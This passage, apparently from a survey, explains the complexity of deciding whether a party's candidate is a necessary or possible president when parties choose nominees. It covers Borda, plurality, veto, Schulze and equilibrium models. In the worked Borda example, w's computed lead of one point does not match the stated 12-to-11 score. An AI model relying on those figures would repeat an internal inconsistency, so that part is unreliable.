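| 1 | p > w > a1 > a2 > b1 > b2 |
| 2 | p > a1 > w > b2 > b1 > a2 |
| 3 | p > w > b2 > b1 > a1 > a2 |
| 4 | w > a2 > p > b2 > a1 > b1 |
| 5 | w > b1 > p > a1 > b2 > a2 |

1. Three voters prefer p to w and two prefer w to p, so w starts one point behind.
2. Candidate a1 contributes −1 to w's lead (voter 2), a2 contributes +1 (voter 4), b1 contributes +1 (voter 5), and b2 contributes nothing.
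3. From each party, take the member with the largest contribution, here a2 and b1. Then w leads by −1 + 1 + 1 = 1 point.

Candidate w therefore beats p by 12 points to 11, and p is not a necessary president. With any other pair of nominees, p wins or ties. If w had not beaten p, the algorithm would have tried each other possible rival in turn. It does not need to compare combinations of nominees, because each party's best choice against p is the same whichever candidates the other parties nominate. With thirty parties of two members each, trying every set of nominees would take about a billion elections, while this method takes fewer than sixty rounds.

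### Why plurality is harder here

Faliszewski and his co-authors had already proved Necessary President coNP-complete for plurality, and later work covered k-approval and k-veto. Cechlárová and Schlotter extend the result to every rule in which only a fixed number of top places earn points, such as Formula 1's scale, and to every rule in which all but a fixed number of bottom places earn the same points. The problem is coNP-complete even if no party has more than two members.

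Their proof for plurality starts from the satisfiability problem, in the version that Dey and Misra used for incomplete ballots. Each variable becomes a party with two members, "true" and "false", so the nominations assign a truth value to each variable. With q clauses, 2q + 1 voters always vote for p and 2q + 2 always vote for w. Two more voters for each clause rank its three literals first and p next. If the parties nominate at least one literal from every clause, p gets none of these votes and loses to w by one. If some clause has no nominee, both its voters vote for p, who wins. So p is a necessary president exactly when no assignment satisfies the formula.

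Under veto, each clause's voters rank its three literals last, with w just above them. One voter always vetoes p, and two voters for each variable always veto that variable's nominee. Candidate w avoids every veto only if at least one literal from each clause is nominated, and otherwise gets at least two vetoes. In both proofs, nominating a second literal from the same clause changes nothing for p or w, so a nominee's effect depends on who else is nominated.

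Necessary President is therefore easier for Borda, the rule with the most distinct scores. The equal steps between Borda's scores matter more than the number of scores, because they make each candidate's contribution independent of everyone else's. Formula 1's scale also has many distinct scores, but its steps are unequal and Necessary President is hard for it. Cechlárová and Schlotter's classes do not include the Dowdall rule. Their algorithm does not work for it, because an extra nominee above both p and w would change the gap between them.

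For the hard rules, the problem is fixed-parameter tractable in the number of different rankings that voters cast, but W[2]-hard in the number of parties. Faliszewski and his co-authors found a polynomial-time algorithm for plurality when candidates lie on a left-right line and each voter likes candidates less the further those candidates are from the voter's favourite point.

Borda's advantage does not extend to Possible President, which asks whether p can win at all. This problem is NP-hard for Borda even with three voters and parties of two candidates. As with necessary and possible winners on incomplete ballots, the algorithm for Necessary President can check each rival separately, but a possible president must stay ahead of all rivals with the same set of nominees.

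Necessary President can also be solved in polynomial time for some rules based on head-to-head contests. Cechlárová and Schlotter give algorithms for Copeland and maximin, but prove the problem coNP-complete for Ranked Pairs, which accepts majority preferences from the strongest down and skips any that would complete a cycle. The Schulze rule, which the Debian and Wikimedia communities have used, compares candidates through chains of head-to-head wins. Cechlárová, Rothe and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the Complexity Landscape of Nominee Selection in Schulze Voting*, show that both president problems can be solved in linear time with two voters. With three or more voters, Possible President is NP-complete and Necessary President coNP-complete. A nominee's effect again depends on other parties' choices, because the nominee may belong to a chain that exists only if those parties nominate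 the other candidates in it.

Both president problems leave out what the other parties want. *Computing Equilibrium Nominations in Presidential Elections* (Faliszewski, Kaźmierowski and colleagues, 2025) studies plurality elections in which parties choose their nominees strategically. In an equilibrium, no party could do better by changing only its own nominee. In an earlier model by Paul Harrenstein and colleagues, parties choose nominees on a left-right line and each voter supports the nearest one. Even with two parties, an equilibrium may not exist. Finding one is NP-complete in general but takes linear time with two parties.
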